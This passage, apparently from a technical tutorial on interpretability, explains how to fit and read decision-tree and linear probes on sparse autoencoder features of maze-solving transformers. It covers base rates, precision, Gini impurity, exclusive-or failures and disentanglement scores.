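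The replacement can itself become a cue. The corner (2,0) has only two neighbours, so the new passage is always the same one, and a probe could learn to detect that passage instead. Passages nearer the centre usually have several possible replacements, which researchers can vary.

### Base rates and outer walls

An *n*×*n* grid has 2*n*(*n* − 1) grid-adjacent pairs, and a loop-free maze that reaches every cell has *n*² − 1 connections. Such a 6×6 maze connects 35 of its 60 adjacent pairs, so a probe that always answered "present" would be right 58% of the time without using the activations. With equal numbers of both labels, it would be right 50% of the time.

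The wall probes of Ivanitskiy and colleagues have a higher baseline because of the outer walls. A 6×6 maze needs 144 probes, and the 24 on the boundary can always answer "wall". The other 120 test the 60 pairs from both sides, so 70 should find an opening and 50 a wall. Guessing "wall" on the boundary and "open" everywhere else gives

$$\frac{24 + 70}{144} = \frac{94}{144} \approx 65\%$$

An average accuracy of 90% would correspond to 88% on the inner pairs, where the baseline is 58%. These numbers are only illustrative, because Ivanitskiy and colleagues do not state the size of the mazes they probed.

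The 65% is a minimum because some connections are more common than others, so the best fixed guess can differ from pair to pair. Of the 192 possible loop-free 3×3 mazes, 136 (71%) contain any given passage along the edge of the grid, but 112 (58%) contain any given passage into the central cell. These frequencies hold for Wilson's algorithm, which picks all loop-free mazes with equal probability, but depth-first search has different ones. In version 1.3.2, maze-dataset's *maze_dataset.generation.generators* module by default starts its depth-first search in any row or column except the last, which may make the frequencies slightly lopsided. Counting how often each connection occurs in the generated mazes is safer than assuming a common rate.

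Mixing maze sizes gives the probe another cue. Stan and Terry's training data combined full 5×5 mazes with sparse 6×6 ones, and some passages can exist only in the larger grid. If all the positives for such a passage come from 6×6 mazes and most of the negatives come from 5×5 mazes, any feature that indicates maze size will help the probe tell them apart. The positives and negatives should therefore come from the same kind of maze.

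### Connections that give each other away

A 2×2 maze without loops has exactly three of its four possible connections, so any three of them determine the fourth. The total is fixed in larger mazes too. If $x_e$ is 1 when connection *e* is present and 0 when it is absent, then in a full *n*×*n* maze

$$x_e = (n^2 - 1) - \sum_{e' \neq e} x_{e'}$$

The right-hand side is a weighted sum, which a linear probe can compute. At the path marker, a linear probe could therefore predict the 60th connection of a 6×6 maze perfectly from the other 59, even if the model did not represent the 60th.

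A shallow decision tree can use local rules, although it cannot add up 59 features. For example, a corner cell must have at least one open passage. Of the 192 possible 3×3 mazes, 56 have the passage from (0,0) to (0,1) closed, and all 56 have the passage from (0,0) to (1,0) open. In the other 136 mazes, where the passage to (0,1) is open, the one to (1,0) is closed in 56, or 41%. A stump that read only the passage to (1,0) and predicted the opposite for (0,1) would score (100% + 41%)/2, or about 71%, on balanced data. A feature that encodes the passage to (1,0) would therefore look like a weak representation of the passage to (0,1).

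This is mainly a problem at the path marker and in later layers, where one vector can contain information from the whole list. Other generation settings create more dependence between passages. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024) examines networks trained on mazes whose start is always a dead end, so if one passage from the start is open, the others are closed.

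One remedy is to add loops, which the maze-dataset library can do by opening each remaining wall of a loop-free maze with probability *p*. A 6×6 maze with *p* = 0.1 has 37.5 connections on average, and the total varies. The corner rule still holds, however, because every cell is still reachable. A stronger remedy, which the library also supports, is to sample every connection independently, so that the state of one passage gives no information about any other. With a probability of 0.5, about half the pairs are open. Filtering can bring some dependence back. Ivanitskiy, Sandoval and colleagues show that mazes with loops often have no valid endpoints when the start and end must be dead ends, and discarding those mazes changes the distribution.

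A model trained on loop-free mazes may process mazes with independent connections differently, though some evidence suggests that this need not be a serious problem. Ivanitskiy and colleagues tested jirpy, their stronger model, on 6×6 mazes with *p* = 0.1, and 87.1% of its paths respected the walls, compared with 84.0% on loop-free mazes. List length is also manageable. For 5×5 mazes in which each connection is present independently with probability 0.5, about 92% of lists have no more than 24 entries, the length for a full loop-free maze of that size. A reasonable design is to fit the probe on loop-free mazes and test it on both kinds. If accuracy drops on the mazes with independent connections while the model still solves them, the probe was probably relying on the dependence between connections in loop-free mazes.

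### Balanced data and precision

If the two classes are balanced, a probe can't score well by always giving the more common answer. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) discards surplus examples separately within the training and test sets for this reason. Researchers with too few positives can instead keep every example and give the rarer class more weight, as in one of the datasets in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026). Either way, the training labels no longer reflect how often the connection occurs.

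Suppose a probe is right on 99% of positives and 99% of negatives. Someone then runs it on every semicolon in a 6×6 maze that contains the connection, so only 1 semicolon in 35 is a true positive. The precision, meaning the share of its "present" answers that are correct, is

$$\frac{0.99 \times 1}{0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 34} \approx 74\%$$

About a quarter of the detections are false. If the test also includes mazes without the connection, the share of semicolons that are positive falls to about 1 in 60, and precision falls to 63%. To reach 99% precision when 1 semicolon in 35 is positive, the probe would have to misclassify only 0.03% of the negatives.

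Balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on positives and accuracy on negatives, does not show this. The next table compares three probes for the pair (2,2) and (2,3) when 1 example in 35 is positive, assuming all other pairs are equally likely to appear in the list.

| Probe | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on 99% of each class | 99% | 99% | 74% |
| Always answers "absent" | 97% | 50% | undefined |
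| Detects only the cell (2,2) | 95% | 97% | 37% |

Plain accuracy barely distinguishes the three. Balanced accuracy exposes the constant answer, and precision exposes the probe that detects only one cell.

A change in base rates can also make a good probe look useless. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained linear probes on a Sudoku-solving transformer to detect whether a given digit was already present in a given row, column or box. They used 5,120 puzzles for training and 1,280 for testing, and took the activations just after the initial clues. The probes were perfect in the middle layers. When they applied the same probes later in the solution, the share of completely correct answers fell towards zero, because the thresholds suited a sparse board and nearly every digit was now present.

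The probes' AUC remained at 1.0 throughout. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative, so it depends on neither the threshold nor the base rate. It therefore cannot replace precision, which does depend on the base rate. If the 99% probe in the table gave only yes-or-no answers, its AUC would be 0.99 at any base rate.

Useful results for each connection include the accuracy of the best fixed guess, the probe's accuracy on each class, its AUC, and its precision at the natural base rate. For probes meant to reconstruct a whole maze, researchers should also report the share of mazes reconstructed without errors. If each of the 60 pairs in a 6×6 maze has a 99% chance of being right and the errors are independent, only about 55% of the reconstructed mazes will be completely correct.

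## Fitting a shallow decision tree and reading it

A decision tree starts with all the labelled vectors in one group and divides them one test at a time. scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, the guide to a widely used Python implementation, describes the standard algorithm. Applied to SAE features at the semicolons, it has four steps:

1. For every feature and every threshold, divide the examples into those where the feature's strength is above the threshold and those where it is not.
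2. Measure how mixed the labels "present" and "absent" are in the two groups, and keep the test that leaves them least mixed.
3. Repeat the search within each group, until the tree reaches a depth limit, the group is too small to divide, or all its labels agree.
4. Give each final group, known as a leaf, the more common label among its training examples.

The algorithm is greedy, meaning it picks the best test at each step and never revises an earlier one. Most software works this way because finding the best possible tree as a whole generally takes too much computation.

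### The drop in Gini impurity

The usual measure of mixing is the Gini impurity. If a share *p* of a group has the label "present", the impurity is

$$H = p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p)$$

This is the probability that two examples drawn at random from the group, with replacement, have different labels. It is 0.5 for an even mixture and 0 when all the labels agree. The score of a test is the average impurity of the two groups it creates, weighted by their sizes:

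$$G = \frac{n_1}{n} H_1 + \frac{n_2}{n} H_2$$

Suppose there are 5,000 examples with the connection and 5,000 without it, and that one test divides them as follows:

| Group | Present | Absent | Impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.5 |
| Feature above the threshold | 4,900 | 100 | 2 × 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.039 |
| Feature at or below the threshold | 100 | 4,900 | 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.039 |

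The groups are equally large, so the average impurity is also 0.039, a drop of 0.461. If the tree stops here, it is a stump that classifies 9,800 of the 10,000 examples (98%) correctly.

A second test could divide the upper group again. Say that another feature picks out 60 of its 100 absent examples and none of the present ones. Accuracy rises to 98.6%, and the average impurity falls by a further 0.012. Whether that is worth an extra test depends on the purpose. Pruning makes the trade-off explicit by removing branches that don't earn their place. Minimal cost-complexity pruning, the method in scikit-learn, looks for the subtree that minimises

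$$R_\alpha(T) = R(T) + \alpha \times (\text{number of leaves})$$

where *R*(*T*) is the average impurity of the leaves and α is a price per leaf. The second test adds one leaf and saves 0.012, so it survives a price of 0.01 but not one of 0.02. The first test would survive any price below 0.461.

The search is fast because it only needs to try thresholds between neighbouring observed values, and most SAE features are zero on most examples. If 21 features are active in each vector, 10,000 vectors contain about 210,000 non-zero activations, so there are at most that many thresholds to try. The raw residual stream has 512 entries per vector, and their values are almost never equal, so there would be about five million thresholds.

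### Reading the fitted tree

Each path from the top of the tree to a leaf is a rule, such as "feature A is above 0.5 and feature B is above 0.8, so the connection is present". The numbers of training examples in the leaves matter as much as the features, because a split can reduce the impurity without changing any predictions. If the upper group in the example splits into 4,000 present with 20 absent and 900 present with 80 absent, the impurity falls slightly, but both leaves still predict "present". The tree then includes a second feature that doesn't improve its accuracy.

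The exact threshold usually means little. If a connection's feature is positive at that connection's semicolon and zero at every other, any threshold between zero and the smallest positive value works equally well. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained trees on SAE features of language models to recognise dangerous questions about biology. In a depth-two tree they show as an example, all the thresholds were close to zero, so each test checked whether a feature was active.

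Feature importances summarise larger trees. A feature's importance is the total drop in impurity from its tests, weighted by the share of examples that reach them and scaled so that all the importances add up to one. In the two-test example, the first feature has an importance of 97.5% and the second 2.5%. The entropy of the importances,

$$-\sum_i q_i \log_2 q_i$$

where $q_i$ is the importance of feature *i*, measures how widely the tree spreads its reliance. It is 0 bits for a stump, 1 bit for two equally important features, and 0.17 bits in the example.

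The tree identifies a feature only by its number, so the researcher still has to find out when that feature is active. Spies and colleagues looked at the inputs that activated the chosen features most strongly. For the connection between (4,4) and (4,5), Stan's specific feature was most active at the semicolon after that connection, whichever cell the list named first. Inspecting weak and moderate activations too is safer, because the strongest ones can mislead. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes a language-model neuron that responded to many unrelated word sequences, which its top 20 examples alone would not have revealed.

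A feature can also predict a label accurately without representing the concept the label names. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a single SAE feature that distinguished AI-written from human text with an AUC of 0.82. The feature responded mainly to punctuation, which differed between the two groups in the dataset. AI texts more often ended in a full stop, and human texts in a space.

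### SAE features instead of raw coordinates

A tree can only test one input at a time, so the choice of inputs is crucial. If two raw coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a connection is present exactly when $x_1 + x_2 > 1$, the boundary between present and absent is a diagonal line. A linear probe can classify every example correctly using a single direction that weights the two coordinates equally.

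The tree has to approximate the diagonal with a staircase of horizontal and vertical cuts. The best one-level tree, or stump, tests whether one coordinate exceeds 0.5 and reaches 75% accuracy. Each further level can at best halve the error, so two levels can reach 87.5% and five can reach 98.4%. Reaching 98% takes at least 24 threshold tests on the two coordinates, and someone reading that tree could easily miss that the fact has a simple linear form.

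There is no reason to expect a connection to line up with one raw coordinate of the residual stream. As Gurnee and colleagues explain, the neurons inside an MLP each pass through a nonlinear function, which makes single neurons more likely to have separate meanings. The residual stream has no such step. Rotating the whole space, and changing the weights that read from it and write to it to match, would leave the model's computation essentially unchanged. It would also leave the accuracy of an ordinary linear probe unchanged, but a decision tree that needed only one split before the rotation could need many afterward, because each split tests a single coordinate.

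An SAE can remove the problem by making the diagonal direction a feature, which the tree can then split with one threshold. This works only if the SAE has learned that direction, so a tree may fail on SAE features because the SAE is poor, even if the transformer represents the connection well.

Spies and colleagues trained their SAEs, which had 2,048 features each, for about a million steps, using batches of 1,024 and a sparsity penalty weight of 0.01. A technique called ghost gradients kept features from becoming permanently inactive. Replacing the activations with the SAEs' reconstructions hardly affected the models' output.

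Most of these features did not represent connections. The most common kind in both models was more diffuse and harder to interpret. Even if each of the 84 adjacent pairs in a 7×7 grid had its own feature, those features would make up only 4% of the list, so the researchers needed a way to find them.

Accuracy alone would not justify the extra step. Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with five standard methods on 113 classification tasks, using activations from a large language model. With ample, balanced data, they selected the best method for each task on validation data and chose an SAE probe for 14 tasks. Adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered average test accuracy. But they were testing which probe predicts best, whereas the maze study's aim was to find which directions to examine and change. They also suggest repeating the comparison on board-game models, where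 researchers know the true features.

### Why the maze study turned to trees

Spies and colleagues turned to decision trees when their comparison of mazes with and without a connection proved unreliable. The path features changed too, and the relevant features changed by very different amounts. For the connection between (4,4) and (4,5), Stan's specific feature reached a maximum of 12.0 in the examples they show, while the general semicolon feature reached only 1.5. Ranking features by the size of their change would put the semicolon feature far below the specific one, and possibly below many irrelevant features with larger scales.

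Differences in scale don't affect a tree, because its tests depend only on the order of a feature's values. Multiplying every strength by ten would multiply the threshold by ten and leave the groups the same. A tree trained on thousands of different mazes can also leave out the path features if they vary as much among the positive examples as among the negative ones.

Spies, Russo and Shanahan (2022), in *Sparse Relational Reasoning with Object-Centric Representations*, used a precursor of this method on networks that answer questions about how shapes in a picture relate to one another. One such network, PrediNet, has a module that compares pairs of objects and outputs a list of numbers, each supposed to capture one relation. The researchers fitted a separate tree to each number, using the vectors for two objects as input. They then replaced the module with the trees and measured how much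 the whole network's performance dropped. A small drop would indicate that simple rules about pairs of objects can replace the module.

The 2022 study also pruned the trees with a range of penalties per leaf, counted the remaining nodes, and calculated the entropy of the feature importances. When training pushed the module's weights towards zero, the trees became smaller and used fewer features, though they still needed many nodes to match the module well. A network that performed badly could also yield simple trees, so the study concentrated on a task that all the networks handled well. Its trees had to stand in for part of a working network, whereas those in the maze study only predict a label.

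### Linear probes, k-sparse probes and random forests

Other probes can take the same SAE features as input. They differ in the rules they can express and in how much a reader can learn from the result.

| Probe | What it can express | What can be read from it |
|---|---|---|
| Stump | One feature above or below a threshold | The feature and the threshold |
| Shallow tree | Any combination of a few threshold tests | The features, and the conditions under which each one matters |
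| Linear probe | A weighted sum of all the inputs | One direction, usually spread over many inputs |
| k-sparse probe | A weighted sum of at most *k* inputs | A short list of features with their weights |
| Random forest | The combined vote of many trees | The average importance of each feature, but no single rule |

A k-sparse probe is a linear probe with at most *k* non-zero weights. With *k* = 1 it is practically the same as a stump, but k-sparse probes and trees differ when several features each provide some of the evidence. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons that responded to the phrase "social security" but also to many other inputs. The sum of their activations separated the phrase almost perfectly from the other word combinations they observed. A k-sparse probe can use that sum directly, but a tree would have to approximate it with another staircase of splits.

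The hard part is selecting the *k* inputs, because there are about two million ways to choose two features from 2,048 and more than a billion ways to choose three. Gurnee and colleagues first shortlist the inputs whose average values differ most between the classes. They then either train a series of probes that keep fewer and fewer inputs or, for small *k*, use an algorithm that guarantees the best choice from the shortlist. Ranking by average difference is again sensitive to the features' scale, so it makes sense to standardise them first.

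A tree is a better choice than a linear probe when the meaning of one feature depends on another. If feature A matters only when feature B is active, a tree can test B first and then test A only in the branch where B is active, while a linear probe gives A the same weight whether or not B is active.

Random forests train many trees on resampled examples, with random subsets of the features, and combine their votes. This makes the predictions more stable, but nobody can read a rule from hundreds of trees, so forests are more useful as a check. If a forest scores 99% and a stump 70%, the features contain information that the stump doesn't use.

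Another option is to let each test combine several features. *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees* (2021) does this for the features of an image-recognition network, with a penalty that keeps the number of features in each test small. A single oblique test can split the data along a diagonal boundary, but the reader has to interpret a weighted sum at every branch.

In a preliminary comparison, Bricken and colleagues found that decision trees performed better on SAE features than on raw activations, but worse than logistic regression, a standard linear probe. They recommend trees where ease of understanding matters more than performance. In a maze study, it is sensible to fit a linear probe as well, because if it performed much better than the tree, that would suggest the tree had missed some of the relevant code.

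### Exclusive-or

Greedy fitting fails when two features are informative together but useless separately. The standard case is exclusive-or, where the answer is "yes" if exactly one of two conditions holds. The parity of a maze cell is an example, because a cell has odd parity when exactly one of its row and column numbers is odd. In a 6×6 grid, the 18 cells with odd parity are split evenly between odd and even rows, and so are the 18 with even parity, so knowing only whether the row is odd doesn't help predict a cell's parity.

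Suppose the SAE had one feature for odd rows and one for odd columns, but none for parity. A test on either feature would leave both groups evenly mixed, so impurity would stay at 0.5. Yet a tree that tested the row and then the column would be right every time. As *Top-down induction of decision trees* (2019) points out, switching to another measure of impurity doesn't help, because the gain is zero for all of them.

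If the other 2,046 features are irrelevant, chance variation in the sample will determine the first test, which has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of using one of the two useful features. Mahfoud, Boukachab and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Decision Trees as Amortized Structure Inference*, tested a milder version with 1,000 examples and at most 20 features, two of which determined the label by exclusive-or. Random forests built from greedy trees were perfect when there were few irrelevant features. Adding more reduced accuracy slightly if they were binary and substantially if they were continuous.

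*Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (Tan, Klusowski and Balasubramanian, 2024) proves that, for independent, evenly balanced yes-or-no features, the number of examples a greedy tree or random forest needs to learn an exclusive-or grows exponentially with the number of features. The best-fitting tree, if one could find it, would need only a number proportional to the logarithm of the feature count. Real SAE features are neither independent nor evenly balanced, so one of the two features in an exclusive-or will often give a faint signal by itself. The paper shows that greedy trees still perform poorly in such cases unless the sample is large enough to detect that signal.

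Codes in which both features must be active are much easier for the greedy algorithm to find. If each feature is active half the time and the connection is present only when both are active, splitting on either feature reduces the impurity from 0.375 to 0.25. The algorithm will split on one feature and then on the other.

One remedy is a lookahead algorithm, such as the one in *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025), which scores each possible first test by how well a greedy tree would do after it. On an exclusive-or, the row feature would score well because the score takes into account the column test that follows. With 2,048 features that are either active or inactive, a researcher can also try all 2,096,128 pairs.

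### Duplicates and lucky features

The tree can also leave out an informative feature because it is too similar to another. Suppose features A and B are both active at nearly every semicolon for the same connection, and A is right on 98.0% of the examples and B on 97.9%. The tree splits on A. Within the resulting groups, B barely improves the predictions, so it doesn't appear in the tree and its importance is zero. With a slightly different sample, the tree could split on B and leave out A.

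Probes that search for the smallest useful set of inputs have the same weakness, and Gurnee and colleagues recommend removing the inputs found and searching again. If removing A hardly changes accuracy, the SAE has a substitute. If accuracy falls to 50%, A was the only source the tree could use. A single search can give similar information if it lists every feature whose first test has an accuracy within, say, one percentage point of the best.

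Luck is a concern because the algorithm compares so many features. Suppose that none of the 2,048 features contains any information, that each is active on a random half of the examples, and that the rule is to predict "present" whenever the feature is active. With *n* balanced examples, the accuracy of one such rule varies around 50% with a standard deviation of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. The best of 2,048 will typically be about 3.4 standard deviations above the average:

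$$0.5 + 3.4 \times \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}} \approx \begin{cases} 52\% & \text{for } n = 10{,}000 \\ 67\% & \text{for } n = 100 \end{cases}$$

On new examples, the winner's accuracy would fall back to about 50%. A tree that can also reverse the rule and choose the threshold is even more likely to find a match by chance. But most SAE features are active on far fewer than half of the examples, which makes accidental matches less likely.

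An accuracy of 98% on 10,000 examples cannot be luck of this kind. The second test could more easily be luck. In the worked example, each group has 5,000 examples after the first test, but only 100 are exceptions, and a feature that happens to match some of them will look useful.

### Depth, leaf size and repeated fits

scikit-learn suggests a depth of three as a starting point. For a connection probe it is better to begin with a stump and add one level at a time, because the purpose is to find out how few features are enough. The number of leaves can double with every level, so depth quickly uses up both the data and the reader's patience.

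The guide suggests starting with a minimum leaf size of five examples and says that one often works best when there are few classes. Those values suit prediction. For reading a tree fitted to 10,000 examples, a minimum of 50 or 100 is more cautious, because every test shown is then based on a reasonable number of examples. A minimum of 100 would prevent the second test in the worked example, because its smaller leaf has only 60 examples. If such exceptions matter, the researcher can collect more of them and fit a separate tree.

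Choosing the depth requires data that the tree was not fitted on. Bricken and colleagues tried several depths and chose five using a held-out validation set. The chosen depth can score well on that set by chance, so the final accuracy should be measured on a third set of mazes that was not used to fit the tree or choose its depth.

Small changes in the data can produce a completely different tree, so one fitted tree gives little idea of how stable its choice of features is. Refitting the tree on perhaps 20 random resamples of the training mazes, and recording the first feature each time, is a useful check. If the same feature comes first in all 20, sampling accidents are an unlikely explanation. If one feature comes first 11 times and another 9 times, that suggests the two are near-duplicates, which a removal test can confirm. If the first feature is different almost every time, that suggests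 no single feature is informative.

Resampling the mazes doesn't change the SAE, and another SAE might divide the same activations differently. Spies and colleagues trained a second SAE on Stan and again found a general feature and specific ones. Feature numbers are arbitrary in each SAE, so comparisons between SAEs have to use the features' directions or the inputs that activate them.

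## Telling one-feature from many-feature encodings

Spies and colleagues fitted a tree for every rightward and downward connection in the grid. In Terry, each connection had its own SAE feature that marked it almost perfectly. Feature 250, for example, stood for the passage between (1,2) and (1,3). In Stan, each tree combined a feature specific to its connection with feature 1422, a general semicolon feature that all the trees shared. A second SAE trained on Stan gave the same pattern.

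This is surprising, because Stan's attention heads divide the cells among themselves more neatly than Terry's do. Spies and colleagues speculate that Stan does not fully separate position information from its representation of the maze. They add that this could explain why earlier researchers failed to edit such models along linear probe directions, since an edit along a single direction would change the semicolon feature as well as the connection. The study did not test either explanation directly.

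Knowing which features a tree uses is also not enough to identify the encoding. If there are two, the tree may use both together, or each may cover some of the cases. If there is only one, the tree may have left out a duplicate feature.

### Five encodings and their signatures

A connection could be encoded in at least five ways:

- Single feature: one feature is active exactly when the connection is present.
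- Conjunction: the connection is present only when features A and B are both active.
- Duplicates: A and B each mark the connection without the other's help.
- Split by context: A marks the connection in some cases and B in the rest, depending perhaps on which cell the list names first.
- Widely distributed: many features each provide a little evidence.

Three accuracy measurements help to distinguish one-feature from many-feature encodings: that of a stump, that of deeper trees, and that after deleting the top feature and refitting. The numbers below are invented for a hypothetical dataset of 10,000 examples, half of them with the connection present.

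| Encoding | Stump | Deeper trees | Top feature deleted, tree refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single feature | 98% | 98% | about 50% |
| Conjunction | 80% | 100% from depth two | 80% at any depth |
| Duplicates | 98% | 98% | just under 98% |
| Split by context | 80% | 100% from depth two | 70% at any depth |
| Widely distributed | 60% | 65% at depth three, 68% at depth five | no change |

In the conjunction, A and B are both active on all 5,000 positives. Of the 5,000 negatives, 2,000 have only A active, 2,000 have only B active and 1,000 have neither. A stump on A correctly classifies every positive and the 3,000 negatives where A is inactive, or 8,000 of the 10,000 examples. Testing B as well removes the 2,000 errors. Without A, the tree can test only B, which also classifies 8,000 correctly.

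In the split encoding, A is active on 3,000 positives, B is active on the other 2,000, and neither is active on any negative. A stump on A again classifies 8,000 examples correctly, and adding a test of B again corrects the rest. If A is deleted, the tree identifies only B's 2,000 positives and classifies 7,000 examples correctly.

The conjunction and the split look almost the same in the table, but their stumps make opposite errors. The conjunction's stump has 2,000 false positives and no false negatives, so the tree tests B in the branch where A is active. The split's stump has 2,000 false negatives and no false positives, so the tree tests B in the branch where A is inactive. Researchers who report a two-feature tree should say which branch contains the second test and give the false-positive and false-negative rates separately.

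A widely distributed encoding might consist of 101 features that each agree with the label 60% of the time, independently of one another given the label. A majority vote of all 101 would be right about 98% of the time, but a tree of depth five can use at most five of them to classify any one example. Deleting one feature has almost no effect, because 100 equally good ones remain. The best sign of this encoding is a linear probe that does far better than any shallow tree. The SAE features of Stan and Terry are unlikely to encode the label this way, because about 50 of the 101 features would be active on a typical example, and their SAEs average only 28 and 21 active features in total. The raw coordinates of the residual stream are more likely to use this encoding.

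The deletion test can also mislead, because accuracy falls to 50% only if no other feature helps at all. If the negatives come from all the other pairs of cells, a feature that detects just one of the connection's two cells could keep accuracy high and so look like a duplicate. This mistake is less likely if the negatives share a cell with the target.

### Completeness and the effective number of features

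Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, proposed a score called completeness, which is high when a few entries of a representation are enough to predict a fact. It is one minus the normalised entropy of the feature importances. With *H* for the entropy in bits and *L* for the number of features,

$$C = 1 - \frac{H}{\log_2 L}$$

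Completeness is 1 if a single feature has all the importance and 0 if all *L* features are equally important. With 2,048 features, $\log_2 L$ is 11, and dividing by 11 makes most differences between small trees look negligible:

| Equally important features | Completeness | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 4 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 16 |
| 45 | 0.50 | 45 |

A reader would be unlikely to guess from a completeness of 0.91 that the tree needed two features where the ideal is one. The score also depends on the number of features in the SAE. If the SAE had 4,096 features and the tree still used the same two, completeness would rise to 0.92.

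The effective number of features, $2^H$, avoids both problems because it doesn't depend on *L* and gives sensible values when the importances are unequal. In the conjunction above, A has 43% of the importance and B has 57%, so *H* is 0.99 bits and the effective number is 1.98. If the importances were 97.5% and 2.5%, the effective number would be 1.1, which fairly describes a tree whose second feature contributes very little.

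The effective number cannot replace the other tests. The split by context has the same importances as the conjunction, and so the same effective number. Duplicates can give 1 in a single tree, which uses one duplicate and ignores the other, or 2 in a random forest or an average over trees fitted to different samples, which divides the importance between them. An effective number of 2 from a forest could therefore indicate a conjunction or a pair of duplicates, and only deletion would distinguish them.

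Eastwood and Williams's companion score, disentanglement, is more sensitive to the pattern in Stan. It measures how many facts each feature helps to predict. A feature that matters for only one connection scores 1, and a feature that matters equally for all of them scores 0. The overall score weights these values by importance. If feature 1422 had the same share *w* of the importance in every tree, and the specific features had the rest, Stan's disentanglement would be

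$$D = w \times 0 + (1 - w) \times 1 = 1 - w$$

With a hypothetical *w* of 0.4, disentanglement would be only 0.6, while completeness would stay at 0.91. Terry would score about 1 on both. The names are easy to confuse, and Spies and colleagues swap the two definitions in the appendix to their 2022 study of relational reasoning.

All these scores depend on how the researcher estimates importance. In *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) trained more than 14,000 models on eight image datasets. They estimated how facts relate to representation entries using boosted trees, mutual information and support vector machines, and found that the ranking of the models often changed with the method. They recommend using boosted trees or mutual information, and ideally both. Two runs of the scores agreed fairly well with 10,000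 examples but much less well with 100. By that standard, the maze study had enough examples per connection.

### Loss-capacity curves

A shallow tree can score badly because the features contain little information about the connection, or because they contain it in a form that is hard for a tree to use. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) uses loss-capacity curves to separate these cases. The researcher trains probes of increasing capacity and plots the loss of each on new examples. For trees, maximum depth is the natural measure of capacity.

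The lowest point of the curve shows how much information this type of probe can extract, which Eastwood and colleagues call informativeness. How early the curve approaches that point shows how easy the information is to read, which they call explicitness:

$$E = 1 - \frac{A}{\tfrac{1}{2}(\kappa_T - \kappa_1)(\ell_b - \ell^*)}$$

Here *A* is the area between the curve and its own lowest level, $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_T$ are the smallest and largest capacities, $\ell_b$ is the loss from guessing, and $\ell^*$ is the lowest loss possible. An explicitness of 1 means the smallest probe does as well as any larger one. If the loss falls in a straight line from $\ell_b$ to $\ell^*$, explicitness is 0.

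For the invented encodings, with the error rate as the loss and depths from one to five, the denominator is ½ × 4 × 0.5 = 1, so *E* is simply 1 − *A*:

| Encoding | Error at depths 1 to 5 | Explicitness |
|---|---|---|
| Single feature | 2%, 2%, 2%, 2%, 2% | 1.00 |
| Conjunction | 20%, 0%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 0.90 |
| Widely distributed | 40%, 40%, 35%, 35%, 32% | 0.81 |

The score of 0.81 for the distributed code is too high. The formula compares each curve with its own lowest point, but this curve is still falling at depth five, where its error is far above the 2% error of a majority vote. Eastwood and colleagues suggest extending the curve until every representation has reached its lowest loss, and their own forests went to depth 32. For a connection probe, showing the whole curve is more informative than reporting *E* alone.

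How easy a representation is to read also depends on the type of probe. In one test, Eastwood and colleagues used a linear mixture of the true labels, in which every entry contained a little of each label. On photographs of a robot arm, both neural-network probes and random forests fully recovered the labels, so informativeness was 1.0 for both. Explicitness was also 1.0 for the neural-network probes, the smallest of which was linear, but only 0.72 for the forests. Both types of probe had the same information, but only the forests had to approximate diagonal boundaries with many threshold tests.

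A linear probe on the raw activations can reveal a simple linear code that the SAE's features miss, so a tree's curve is most useful alongside the probe's score. If both the tree and the probe do badly, the information may be absent from that position and layer, or encoded nonlinearly. Terry's single features imply a curve that is low and nearly flat from depth one. Stan's curve should drop between depth one and depth two if feature 1422 contributes.

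### What counts as one feature depends on the SAE

Researchers often call an SAE's list of directions its dictionary. Any fact that a linear probe can read is a one-feature encoding in some dictionary, because someone could add the probe's direction to the list and a stump would then find it. A conjunction can also be a single feature. If A and B are 1 when active and 0 otherwise, A + B exceeds 1.5 only when both are active, so a dictionary with a direction for that sum would need only one threshold to detect the conjunction. The finding that Terry has one feature per maze connection and Stan has two is therefore relative to the dictionaries that Spies and colleagues trained.

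SAEs can divide one fact among several features in at least two ways. One is feature splitting, in which a larger or sparser SAE replaces a general feature with more specific ones. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied how SAEs of language models represent the first letter of a word. In one SAE, a feature for lowercase "l" and another for uppercase "L" together covered the words that start with that letter. Chanin and colleagues detect splits with k-sparse probes, counting one when allowing the probe another feature raises its F1 score by more than 0.03. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses the same threshold.

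The threshold also applies to trees. A jump in F1 from one feature to two shows that the second feature helps, but it can occur whether the two features split the cases between them or form a conjunction. Telling these apart still requires checking which branch the second test is on. In a maze, the obvious split would be one feature for each order in which the list can name a pair of cells. Stan's specific feature for (4,4) and (4,5) was active in both orders, which is evidence against that split.

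In feature absorption, a general feature fails to activate in certain cases because a more specific feature activates in its place. In one SAE that Chanin and colleagues examined, a feature for words starting with "S" had an F1 of 0.81 but was inactive on the word "short", where a feature for that word was active instead. The "short" feature's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the linear probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main feature's. But its activation on that word was about five times as strong, so it contributed roughly the same amount along the probe's direction. Removing that component from the "short" feature also removed the feature's effect on the model's spelling.

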